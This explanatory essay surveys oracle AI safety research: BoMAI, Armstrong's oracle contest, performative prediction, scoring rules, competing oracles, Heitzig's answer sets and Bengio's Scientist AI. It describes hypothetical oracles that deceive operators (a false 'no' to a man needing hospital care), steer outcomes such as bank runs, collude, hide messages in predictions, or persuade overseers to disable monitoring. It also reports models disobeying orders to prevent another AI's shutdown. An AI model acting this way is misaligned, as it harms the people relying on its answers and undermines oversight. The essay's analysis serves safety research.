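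According to the theorem on lack of ambition, the probability that BoMAI always plans with a harmless model from some episode onwards approaches 1 as the designers make β smaller. In such a model, its actions can't affect the current episode's reward through the outside world, so it has no incentive to seek power there.

The proof assumes that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers, that every sufficiently accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. It comes from a public leaderboard where, among the better-performing programs, those that worked in larger environments used more memory. The theorem does not establish when BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew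 enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the forum post about the design, asked why anyone with such a good model of the world wouldn't just simulate a person and give them a long time to think. The reply was that BoMAI should become far more capable than a person.

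Even an unambitious system may mislead the operator who scores it. Suppose he describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If BoMAI truthfully answers yes, he will leave, and it will receive no reward for the rest of the episode. If ten steps remain and each would bring a reward of 0.8, a false "no" adds 8 points. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because BoMAI needs no power outside the room to get that reward.

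Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their system has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only so far as the operator can tell the difference. They think people can fix this problem by trial and error. For example, a team that finds a flaw in one proposal could ask for the best argument against the next. But that argument would also be designed to convince them, so they might need to ask for a reply, and then a reply to that. With three plausible arguments at each of five stages, there would be 243 lines of debate to follow. Trial and error is also little help when a single mistake does serious harm, as it could if an operator stayed in the room when he needed a hospital.

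### Questions people wanted to ask

Armstrong's 2019 contest had separate prizes for questions to counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles. He announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* a year later. Armstrong thought the best counterfactual entries used the oracle to predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai won the $350 prize in that category and shared the $350 low-bandwidth prize with an entrant called William_S.

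The remaining $300 went to interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Half of it went to the discovery that a hostile AI could pass messages back through a chain of predictions. Evan Hubinger received $50 for a scheme in which the oracle predicts the answer a person gives to a question after the oracle helps with smaller ones. Another entrant pointed out that the oracle could answer every question with an argument for repeating that argument. If every reader repeated it, all the oracle's predictions would be perfect. Christiano received $50 for criticizing the scheme, again giving more weight to what training would actually produce than to incentives.

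William_S's winning entry used the comparison method to find weaknesses in a plan for building a safe AI. People list possible objections, and the oracle picks the one most worth investigating. The people then spend equal time on its choice and on a random objection, and reward the oracle if its choice was more useful. The list can be short, and the people judging the result have investigated both objections themselves.

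Dai's winning entry proposed asking an oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that someone was planning or committing. Police would search the place it named, search further if they found enough evidence, and reward the oracle according to the seriousness of the crime. Dai described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state". The list of possible answers would be long. If it included eight places to search in every 100-metre-wide square of the Earth's surface, one answer would carry about 39 bits, nearly four times as many as an answer from the list of 1,024 branches.

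He also suggested asking for the location and type of the most serious bug in a program. This fits Armstrong's condition well, because the bug exists whether or not the oracle names it, and experts can check the answer quickly. For a program with 100,000 lines and four possible types of bug, each answer would still need almost 19 bits, but ordinary bug-finding software could first narrow down the possible answers.

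Dai's broadest entry asked the oracle to choose the plan with the best consequences from a list that people had written. The people would carry out the plan and later reward the oracle based on how well things went. A commenter pointed out that this could go badly wrong if a hostile AI was about to arise and one of the plans would stop it. The oracle would have an incentive to recommend a different plan, because the hostile AI could then take control of the reward and set it to the maximum. The people who wrote the list might see nothing wrong with any plan on it.

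## What should an oracle say when its answer changes the outcome?

Neither the counterfactual oracle nor the low-bandwidth oracle offers a way to choose what figure a newspaper should print about a shaky bank when that figure will affect whether the bank survives.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast is self-fulfilling if announcing it helps make it true, as when a gloomy forecast about a bank starts a run, and self-defeating if announcing it helps make it false. Suppose a bank has a 90 percent chance of failing unless the regulator rescues it, and her chance of rescuing it equals the forecast she hears. If she hears 90 percent, the bank's chance of failure drops to 9 percent, and the forecast looks wrong afterwards because it made a rescue likely.

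A self-consistent answer is a prediction that is still correct after it is announced. If f(p) is the chance of an event once people have heard the forecast p, p is self-consistent when f(p) = p. In the rescue example, f(p) = 0.9 × (1 − p), so the self-consistent forecast is about 47 percent. The profit forecast of 10.5 in the 26-company experiment was also self-consistent.

Social scientists once doubted that a self-consistent forecast, one that remains correct after people react to it, had to exist. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the dispute to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that correct public prediction of social events was impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, proved that a self-consistent forecast exists if people's reactions are continuous, meaning a tiny change in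 the forecast causes only a tiny change in the result. For a single probability, let f(p) be the event's probability after the forecast p is announced. The graph of f starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so if it has no jumps, f(p) must equal p somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of many quantities at once.

If people's response to a forecast jumps at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast to show them. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) presents a puzzle about a man called Bob, who learns how likely he is to do something and then does the opposite. He acts if the forecast is below 50 percent and otherwise refrains, so no forecast shown to him can be right. If Bob were a little less decisive, and his chance of acting fell smoothly from 100 percent to 0 as the forecast rose from 49 to 51 percent, a forecast of 50 percent would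 be correct. Large crowds of depositors probably also respond smoothly, because different depositors panic at different figures.

### When several answers would come true

The 1954 proofs guarantee at least one self-consistent answer, but there may be several. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast of p, the chance of a run is

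f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each prove accurate if the oracle gave them. By choosing one, the oracle sets the probability of the run, and the question gives no basis for choosing. Any preference it has between outcomes, even one its designers never intended, can determine which forecast it gives without making that forecast false.

An oracle that maximises its expected score does have such a preference. Under the squared-error rule used for the bank forecasts so far, the scores are:

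| Forecast of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.922 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

The oracle scores worst when it gives the honest forecast of 60 percent, because that forecast makes the outcome hardest to predict. It scores best when it announces that a run is certain. That forecast is slightly wrong, but the error lowers the oracle's score by less than the more predictable outcome raises it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that pushing the world towards predictability can be dangerous even when the resulting forecast isn't self-consistent.

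*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier forum version of the same research, proves that any proper scoring rule that treats an event and its absence alike gives higher scores to more extreme self-consistent forecasts. Other proper rules favour one outcome. Armstrong and O'Rorke's rule for getting an oracle to name the riskiest of three banks gives an honest forecast a score equal to the square of the risk. If forecasts were published, a 90 percent risk would score 0.81 and a 10 percent risk 0.01, giving the oracle a strong incentive to start a run. A mirror-image rule would favour the outcome without a run. But designers would then have to decide which outcome is good for every question, and the oracle would still understate the risk, forecasting about 2 percent when the resulting chance was 8 percent.

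A prediction about a bank can lead to only a narrow range of outcomes. But *Predicting perverse donors* considers predictions that lead people to take actions they would never otherwise have considered. Whether a predictor would find these strange predictions depends on whether it can explore enough of them and on how strongly they confirm themselves compared with ordinary ones.

### How training settles on an answer

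The table assumes an oracle that compares forecasts by the score each would lead to. Most predictors learn from data instead. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and gave it its current name. A performative prediction changes the probability of the event it predicts once people learn of it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the work that followed, describes a loop in which developers fit a model and using the model then changes the data.

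Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. For a forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule, this is the same as being self-consistent. They also give conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model. In the newspaper example, suppose developers set each year's forecast to the chance of a run that last year's forecast produced. Starting from 40 percent, the forecasts fall to 35.5, then 30.4, and eventually approach 10. Starting from 70 percent, they rise to 71.8 and eventually approach 90. A forecast of exactly 60 percent would stay the same, but a slightly lower one would move towards 10 and a slightly higher one towards 90.

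Retraining therefore leads to an honest forecast, but not necessarily the one that scores best. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study training that adjusts the forecast while treating the outcome's probability as fixed, which has a similar effect. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more general result, which covers any method that learns from a stream of examples and whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Oesterheld and colleagues think predictors of this kind could be safer because no goal guides the choice among self-consistent answers. The choice instead depends on accidents such as the starting point, which can still lead to the 90 percent forecast.

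An oracle can have a good record of accuracy and still influence the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape events and whose predictions no efficient test can tell from the true outcomes. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which fits a model to people's behaviour, from steering, which changes that behaviour.

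Some training methods reward steering outcomes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a recommendation system judged by how well it predicts clicks, which can improve its score by understanding its users or by driving away those who are hard to predict. They built a small test of whether a learning method would use the second strategy. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later.

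Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it only reduced the error on the current step. Population-based training often failed. This method trains several models at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, so it favors whatever leads to low error later, including the false prediction. Rotating the models among separate environments solved the problem in this test because no model stayed in one environment to benefit from its own influence. Rotation did not work well in a simulated recommendation system.

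A predictor might also fall into self-fulfilling forecasts without any selection of this kind. The safety researcher Abram Demski imagined a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, and readers argued about whether it would have to know that the forecasts were its own. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) describes a version whose model of the world includes an accurate machine called the Predict-O-Matic but treats it like any other object. Such a predictor has no reason to plan its forecasts around their effects. But if the machine's gloomy forecasts have usually come true because people believed them, the predictor may learn that pattern and produce another gloomy forecast.

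The forum comment *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* favours training only on unread forecasts, as the counterfactual oracle does. Another commenter replied that a superintelligent model could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling forecasts exist, even if none appeared in its training. Being able to infer this is not a reason to make such forecasts, and the proposed training would never reward them. But Hudson (2024) lists a related risk in *Joint Scoring Rules*: a model trained only on past events might start to exploit its influence once people use it in situations where it can tell that its forecasts affect the outcome.

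### What a better scoring rule can achieve

The case for proper scoring rules has always rested on the assumption that forecasts don't influence outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. When a forecast does influence the outcome, an honest answer may not earn the best score, even if only one answer would be accurate once given.

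Suppose the self-consistent forecast for the regulator's bank is 30 percent, and each point the oracle's announced forecast is above or below 30 moves the true risk a quarter of a point in the same direction. Readers react too mildly to start a run. An honest forecast of 30 percent scores 0.79 on average. The oracle's best forecast is 20 percent, which lowers the true risk to 27.5 percent and so is 7.5 points too low. It still scores higher, at 0.795, because the outcome is easier to predict when the risk is lower.

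Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this defect in some situations. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-consistent, unless it is 0 or 100 percent. They also prove that under the squared-error rule, if each point of the forecast moves the true risk by at most a quarter of a point, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most 12.5 points. For a logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the limit is between 5 and 6 points.

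For yes-or-no questions, designers can make the error as small as they like, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has extremely uneven penalties. Under one such rule, the penalty for a given misstatement grows exponentially with the forecast. To keep the error below one point when the influence is a quarter, the rule must penalize misstating a probability near two thirds about 65 times as heavily as misstating one near a half. A system trained on that rule might barely learn to forecast near a half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

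Their simulations suggest that the errors are large enough to matter. In 948 randomly generated situations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. The simulated reactions were linear, so this is only a rough guide to real markets or depositors. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model where users can audit the expert, which suggests that changing more than the scoring formula may help.

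### Making oracles compete

A forecast often affects events through one person's decision. The regulator could ask for a separate forecast for each action she might take. The oracle would then have nothing to gain from influencing her after she had acted, but it could still influence which action she takes. Suppose a bank has a 50 percent chance of surviving with a rescue loan and a 25 percent chance without one. If the oracle is honest, she makes the loan and the oracle scores 0.75 on average. If it falsely gives the loan a 20 percent chance of success, she does nothing, nobody tests the false forecast, and the oracle scores 0.8125 on average for its honest forecast about doing nothing.

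The economist Rubi Hudson proposes asking two oracles and rewarding each with its own score minus its rival's. The regulator believes the more favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. If one oracle falsely claims that the loan has a 20 percent chance of success and the other honestly reports 50 percent, she makes the loan, and the dishonest oracle loses 0.09 on average. If both told the same lie, either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. An oracle gains nothing by steering her towards a predictable outcome, because that raises both scores equally.

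Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither oracle can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the regulator takes the action she would choose if she knew the truth. Among rules that don't require designers to say which outcomes are good, only this kind of competition guarantees that. It also removes one motive for the secret deals between oracles that worried Armstrong. The two rewards always add up to zero, so no deal can benefit both oracles if each cares only about this reward.

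The guarantee of honesty is weaker for actions the regulator doesn't take. She also has to describe her options in enough detail. Someone who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the oracles free to influence what he orders. Detailed options needn't make the process slow, because each comparison can halve the list, so ten comparisons find the best of 1,024 options. A published forecast about the bank is harder to handle. Thousands of depositors react to it, and nobody can list all their possible reactions as options, so the regulator would have to keep the forecasts private.

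Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained to maximise their own score became less accurate overall, because they learned to steer the decision-maker away from actions whose outcomes they predicted badly. Competing networks stayed accurate and led to better decisions, and competition also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. The proofs assume that both oracles have access to the true probabilities. The experiments relaxed this slightly by adding random differences between the competing forecasts, but nobody knows how well the method works when one oracle has much more information than the other.

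### Heitzig's set of answers

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, objects only to the oracle's freedom to choose among self-consistent answers. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. He doesn't try to remove the oracle's influence, since people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do.

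His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and a confident answer brings effort and money. If the oracle gives no answer, the baseline chance of success is 40 percent. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent are self-consistent, since each would be accurate if the oracle gave it. The 80 percent forecast is unstable, because a slightly lower forecast leads to an even lower chance of success, and a slightly higher one moves the chance towards 90 percent.

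It isn't enough to require that the result of announcing a set falls somewhere inside it. The set containing only 10 percent passes that test, and so does the set containing only 90, so the oracle would still have a choice. The set of all probabilities passes too, but it tells the founder nothing. Heitzig therefore lets readers narrow the answer down and act on any part of it. The reported set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from their doing so, including the result of ignoring the answer altogether. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which it can build up from nothing:

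1. With no answer, the chance of success is 40 percent, so 40 goes into the set.
2. Announcing 40 percent would lower the chance to about 31 percent, so 31 goes in too.
3. Announcing 31 alone would lead to about 23 percent, and announcing 31 and 40 together would lead to about 27, so both go in.
4. The oracle keeps adding the results of announcing every possible part of the set, along with any values that these results approach.

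The finished set contains everything from 10 to about 26 percent, plus scattered values up to 40. It leaves out 80 and 90 because the baseline lies below the threshold at 80, so the reactions fall towards 10. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, because enlarging a set can only add possible results. If the answer has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

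Heitzig's other rule starts with the baseline and every self-consistent forecast already in the set. The smallest such set that meets the same requirement runs from 10 to 90 percent. The first set is different because it contains only what can develop from silence, whereas this rule treats all self-consistent forecasts alike.

The founder's prospects depend on which rule the designers pick. In Heitzig's model, she responds to the middle of the reported range, but uncertainty pulls the result towards 40 percent, more strongly if the range is wide. By his formula, she has about a 22 percent chance of success if she hears the first set and about a 41 percent chance if she hears the second. The designers, instead of the oracle, have made a choice that affects her company, but they make it openly and before anyone knows which questions it will affect. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better.

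### When the answer is a simple interval

A set with scattered points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. He proves that the smallest suitable interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly asking what would happen if the latest forecast were reported. For the founder, the forecasts are 40, 31, 23, 17, 14 and so on towards 10 percent, so the interval is 10 to 40 percent.

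The proof requires that, as a single forecast rises, the result of announcing it changes continuously and never falls. It also requires that any result of announcing a range could be produced by announcing a single value in that range. The founder's dislike of uncertainty violates this second condition, although her interval is still 10 to 40.

Self-defeating forecasts break the first condition, which is a more serious limitation. In the rescue example, the baseline risk is 90 percent, and announcing that figure lowers the risk to 9 percent. If the regulator reacts to a range as she would to some figure inside it, the smallest suitable interval runs from 9 to 90 percent. That interval is self-consistent but does little to help her decide whether to rescue the bank.

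The interval can also change abruptly. If the founder reacted without the pull of uncertainty, a baseline of 79 percent would give an interval from 10 to 79, while a baseline of 81 would give one from 81 to 90. A small error in estimating the baseline could therefore turn a warning into encouragement. Heitzig defends the jump because it occurs where people's reactions change direction. He rejects reporting the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable forecast instead. With a baseline of 60 percent, the nearest stable forecast would be 90, but the founder's chances would drift down to 10.

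The oracle must also estimate how people would react to many answers it will never give, but people can check only the outcome of the answer it announces. A system that favored a particular result could bias the other estimates and so change the set that the fixed rule selects. Heitzig proposes training the estimating network only for accuracy, with no feedback from the selected set. He offers the method as an addition to Scientist AI, whose designers try to train a predictor to have no stake in results.

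### Does an unread answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig's proposal is partly a reply to counterfactual oracles, which estimate how likely an event is if nobody reads the answer. He objects that anyone who reads the answer knows that this condition is false. When the founder reads "40 percent", her chance falls to 31 percent, so on this view the oracle's answer is accurate only for the case in which she doesn't read it.

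The objection is strongest for readers who can't control how others respond. A depositor wants to know whether her bank will fail now that everyone has seen the forecast. If publishing a forecast of 30 percent starts a run that raises the risk to 80 percent, the published figure gives her false comfort.

The regulator's position is different because she is deciding whether to intervene. In the rescue example, she needs to know that the bank will probably fail if she does nothing. The unread answer of 90 percent gives her that information, and if she acts on it, the bank fails only 9 percent of the time. If she acts on the self-consistent answer of 47 percent, the bank fails 47 percent of the time. This comparison assumes that she responds to the number alone. She might respond differently if she knew that 47 percent already allowed for a possible rescue, but she would then have to work out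 how much of the figure reflected the bank's condition and how much reflected her own likely decision.

A prediction of what would happen if nobody read the answer is also easier to check. Random erasure occasionally leaves the answer unread, which creates the world it describes, and the oracle's reward in that world doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Heitzig's set is harder to check because it relies on estimates of how people would react to answers that are mostly never announced. When an oracle is very capable and its operators don't trust it, this is a good reason to keep asking the counterfactual question, even if the answer needs interpretation.

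The two approaches are compatible, since Heitzig's set always contains the unread answer. Operators can't tell which value that is from an unlabelled interval, so they would learn more if it were labelled. If the regulator learned that the risk was 30 percent with the forecast unread and 80 percent with it published, she would know that most of the danger came from publication and could keep the forecast to herself.

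## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in what its answers bring about?

The designs so far use an oracle that maximises a reward, and they set the reward so that the oracle gains nothing, or as little as possible, from people's reactions to its answers. Another approach is to train a system that never comes to prefer one outcome to another. The most developed version is Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose Montreal non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) described the system as "non-agentic from the outset". It would estimate how probable statements are, without trying to make any of them true.

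In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the full design and a mathematical argument for its safety. They write that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they want to contain the training itself, under conditions that make preferences unlikely to form. They call the resulting predictor disinterested, as a judge is when she gains nothing from either verdict.

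### Separating claims from facts

Ordinary language models are first trained to predict the next word of human writing, and Bengio thinks they pick up human drives in the process. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited models that disobeyed orders so that another AI would not be shut down. He found it hard to explain this behavior as a way to get reward.

Scientist AI's designers would therefore label verified measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems in the training text as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim someone made, with the source and date. If a bank's chief executive writes that the bank is sound, they would record as fact only that she wrote this, leaving open whether the bank is sound.

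The predictor also needs practice answering such questions, so whenever it explains why someone made a claim, it must estimate the probability that the claim is true. Without this rule, it would see statements of fact mainly in mathematics and science, and might treat a factual question about banking as a question about what bankers say.

Scientist AI's training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by giving every possible explanation of the world a starting probability, called the prior, and then updating on all the data. The update multiplies each explanation's probability by how likely that explanation made the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions.

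Suppose the predictor starts with a 30 percent probability that the bank is hiding a large loss, and that chief executives call their banks sound in 90 percent of cases with a hidden loss and 95 percent of cases without one. The chief executive's statement that her bank is sound then lowers the probability only to about 29 percent. If an audit next finds a cash shortfall, which happens at 80 percent of banks with a hidden loss and 5 percent of the others, the probability rises to about 87 percent. A program trained to imitate chief executives would still write that the bank was sound.

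Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly over everything people might ask, so a neural network approximates it. A second component, the explainer, helps with hard questions by generating relevant statements. For the bank, it might generate "the bank is hiding a large loss". If the predictor gives that statement a 25 percent probability, and estimates the bank's chance of failing at 75 percent with the loss and 15 percent without it, the estimated chance of failure is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15, or 30 percent. The explainer only generates statements, and the predictor supplies every probability. Users can read the statements as a record of the reasoning.

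Bengio and colleagues have specified what the relabelling must achieve but haven't written a complete procedure for doing it. They also assume that the simplest explanation of many people's claims will usually involve the facts those claims are about. This is plausible for the shape of the Earth, where measurements and testimony from many sources have to fit together. It is less certain for subjects with few measurements, where "what experts in this field tend to say" might explain the records almost as well as the truth does.

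### Code that can withhold an answer

Ordinary software, which the designers call the scaffold, controls which of the predictor's answers reach users. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the predictor estimate how likely a designated harm is if the answer is released, and how likely it is if no answer is given. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the user sees only a symbol meaning that there is no prediction.

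LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause one of the designated harms, so the scaffold withholds the figure.

The scaffold compares risks by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose the designated harm is a bank run, with a 5 percent chance if the system withholds its forecast and a 60 percent chance if it releases it. Releasing the forecast multiplies the odds by 28.5, which adds about 3.35 to the log-odds. If the threshold is 1, the scaffold withholds the forecast.

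Depositors might also panic when the system stays silent, if they know it does so only when its forecasts are frightening. The comparison accounts for this because the predictor also estimates the effects of silence. But the safety argument uses a system that never answers as its baseline for harm, so it offers little reassurance where never answering would itself be dangerous.

### Which training signals the design forbids

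Consequence-invariant training is training in which no signal depends on what a system's answers cause after their release. The score that training tries to improve, the rule for adjusting the network and the choice between saved versions of it must not favour a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of its answers. Rewarding an oracle for answers its operators keep, or for improving the world, would break this rule.

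To keep a predictor from having a stake in what its answers bring about, developers must also avoid choosing between versions by the accuracy of their released forecasts. In the newspaper example, publishing a forecast of either a 60 or a 90 percent chance of a bank run would make that probability correct, but the 90 percent forecast would score better. If developers released one version giving each forecast and kept the one with the better record, they would keep the one that caused more runs. Krueger and colleagues saw this kind of selection when they copied the best-scoring models.

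The predictor can still learn about the consequences of its answers. Its training includes questions about what would follow if the system released a particular answer, and penalizes it when its responses to those questions depart from the posterior. LawZero illustrates the difference between predicting and steering with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose, then plays badly to make sure it does. A disinterested predictor could foresee that he might do this, but its training would never have rewarded it for making its own predictions come true.

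Each training run uses a fixed set of data. If a published forecast starts a bank run, the developers may add that event to a later predictor's data as an ordinary record, but they can't use it to reward or punish the current predictor. The posterior therefore has to be right about the effects of new forecasts before anyone has observed those effects, based on data about how people reacted to earlier news.

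Chatbots are commonly trained on human approval, which breaks the rule directly because their answers cause the approval. Scientist AI treats praise for a past statement as, at most, evidence about the person who gave it.

Developers' approval could still influence which predictor gets built. If a team dislikes a finished predictor's answers and keeps changing the training data and retraining until it is satisfied, it is selecting predictors by whether it approves of their answers. Bengio and colleagues require the data and the prior to be neutral, but their analysis doesn't cover deliberate manipulation of either. Competition between companies would create the same pressure if customers stayed with the predictors they liked best.

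### A mathematical test for favouritism

Bengio and colleagues also express disinterest as a symmetry. They take futures that are indistinguishable under the prior and swap their labels. A predictor counts as disinterested if its answers stay the same after every such swap, because it then treats the futures alike. They prove that the exact posterior meets this condition.

In one example, a counter moves up or down by one at each step. A predictor forecasts the chance of an upward move, and people's reactions make any forecast between 25 and 75 percent come true. The predictor could therefore drive the counter to 10 without ever being wrong, by forecasting 75 percent whenever the counter is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above 10.

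A test that swaps up and down exposes this. Symmetry requires the forecasts of an upward move at 3 and at −3 to add up to 100 percent, but the steering predictor forecasts 75 percent at both. A predictor that pulls the counter towards 0 still passes, because it forecasts 25 percent at 3 and 75 percent at −3. The test can't detect steering towards an outcome that stays the same when up and down are swapped.

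Real events rarely come in such neat pairs. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries people can describe in ordinary language, which the paper doesn't analyse. The formal requirement applies to the training process, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors whatever its developers do, and the requirement is hard to check from outside. The exact relationship between the symmetry and the plain ban on forbidden signals is still an open problem.

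### The safety bound

With unlimited computing power, training would produce the exact posterior. Real training stops earlier, so the network still makes errors, and these might by chance combine to produce something harmful. The main theorem bounds the probability that this happens.

The designers name a harmful event, such as the system persuading its operators to disable monitoring. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the scaffold would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The argument concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors or very large ones. To persuade its operators to disable monitoring, for example, a predictor might have to understate the risk of hundreds of separate answers.

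Next, the theorem sorts all possible predictors by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. At each level of loss, some share of randomly initialised networks is dangerous. Call the largest of these shares R. Training may make dangerous predictors more common at a given level than they were at the start. Call the largest factor by which it does so C. Then, at every step of training,

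chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose that C is 100:

| Level of loss | Dangerous share before training | Largest possible share after training |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Middle | 1 in 5,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Low | 1 in 20,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

Whatever mixture of levels training produces, the overall chance can't exceed the largest figure in the last column, 1 in 10,000. This completes the proof, but the bound is useful only if R and C are small. If C were a million in this example, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

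### Are dangerous predictors really so rare?

The argument for a small R is that harmful plans require errors in specific places. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor checking a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ predictors would make all 10,000.

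They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and its weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. A neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so one learned mistake can produce thousands of errors. If one predictor in a hundred treated flattering replies as always harmless, and that mistake was enough for it to approve all 10,000, then 1 in 100 predictors would be dangerous.

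An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's pattern of errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per question. Suppose there are a million dimensions, and 10,000 of them matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, about 1 percent of the total squared error falls in those 10,000 dimensions. If doing harm takes 2 percent, fewer than one predictor in 10⁸⁰⁰ has enough error there. But this estimate also depends on errors spreading evenly. As acknowledged in the appendix, it can break down if harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalises.

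C should be small because no training signal favours dangerous predictors because of what their answers would cause. Training might still favour them by accident, if a property that helps a network learn also tends to make it dangerous. The researchers suggest using a harmless stand-in problem to test whether quantities the training method uses, such as the size of its adjustments, can be used to identify dangerous networks.

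Neither number can be calculated in practice. Adversarial testing could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss, but a failed search wouldn't show that R is small. R also describes networks that predict well by chance before any training, and nobody will ever see such a network that is as accurate as a useful system.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the remaining chance of a "challenging and harmful" outcome as astronomically small. The theorem supports that description only if the arguments about R and C are right. A separate result in the paper doesn't depend on those arguments, because it assumes training with unlimited computing power, where the predictor approaches the posterior. That result still requires the posterior to be safe behind the scaffold.

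### What lies outside the guarantee

Even an exact posterior might not be safe, because the scaffold checks answers one at a time. Suppose it allows each answer to add just under 0.1 to the log-odds of harm. If the effects of 50 such answers add up, the odds grow almost 150-fold, and a 1 percent risk becomes about 60 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the posterior is safe over the whole period of use, and suggest a total risk budget as one way to achieve this.

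The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the data contain no sign of some new way for banks to collapse, an honest predictor will miss it, and the result won't count as dangerous. For the same reason, the theorem excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The guarantee also doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or several predictors whose answers affect one another, as in the deals between counterfactual oracles. Designers must also specify the right harms. The paper concedes that a definition of harm able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

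### Could goals arise anyway?

The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses actions by their results, because such systems work in many more situations than rules of thumb do. A commenter objected that the post's examples start with an agent already trapped in a box, whereas developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extending it to new ones.

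The commenter is right about the starting point, but a good predictor may still need some ability to plan. Searching for strong moves, for example, helps in forecasting a chess player's next move. A network can use such a search to predict the player without using it to choose its own answers. But training might produce a network that also plans its answers to serve a hidden aim, and that answers accurately during training because accuracy doesn't interfere with that aim.

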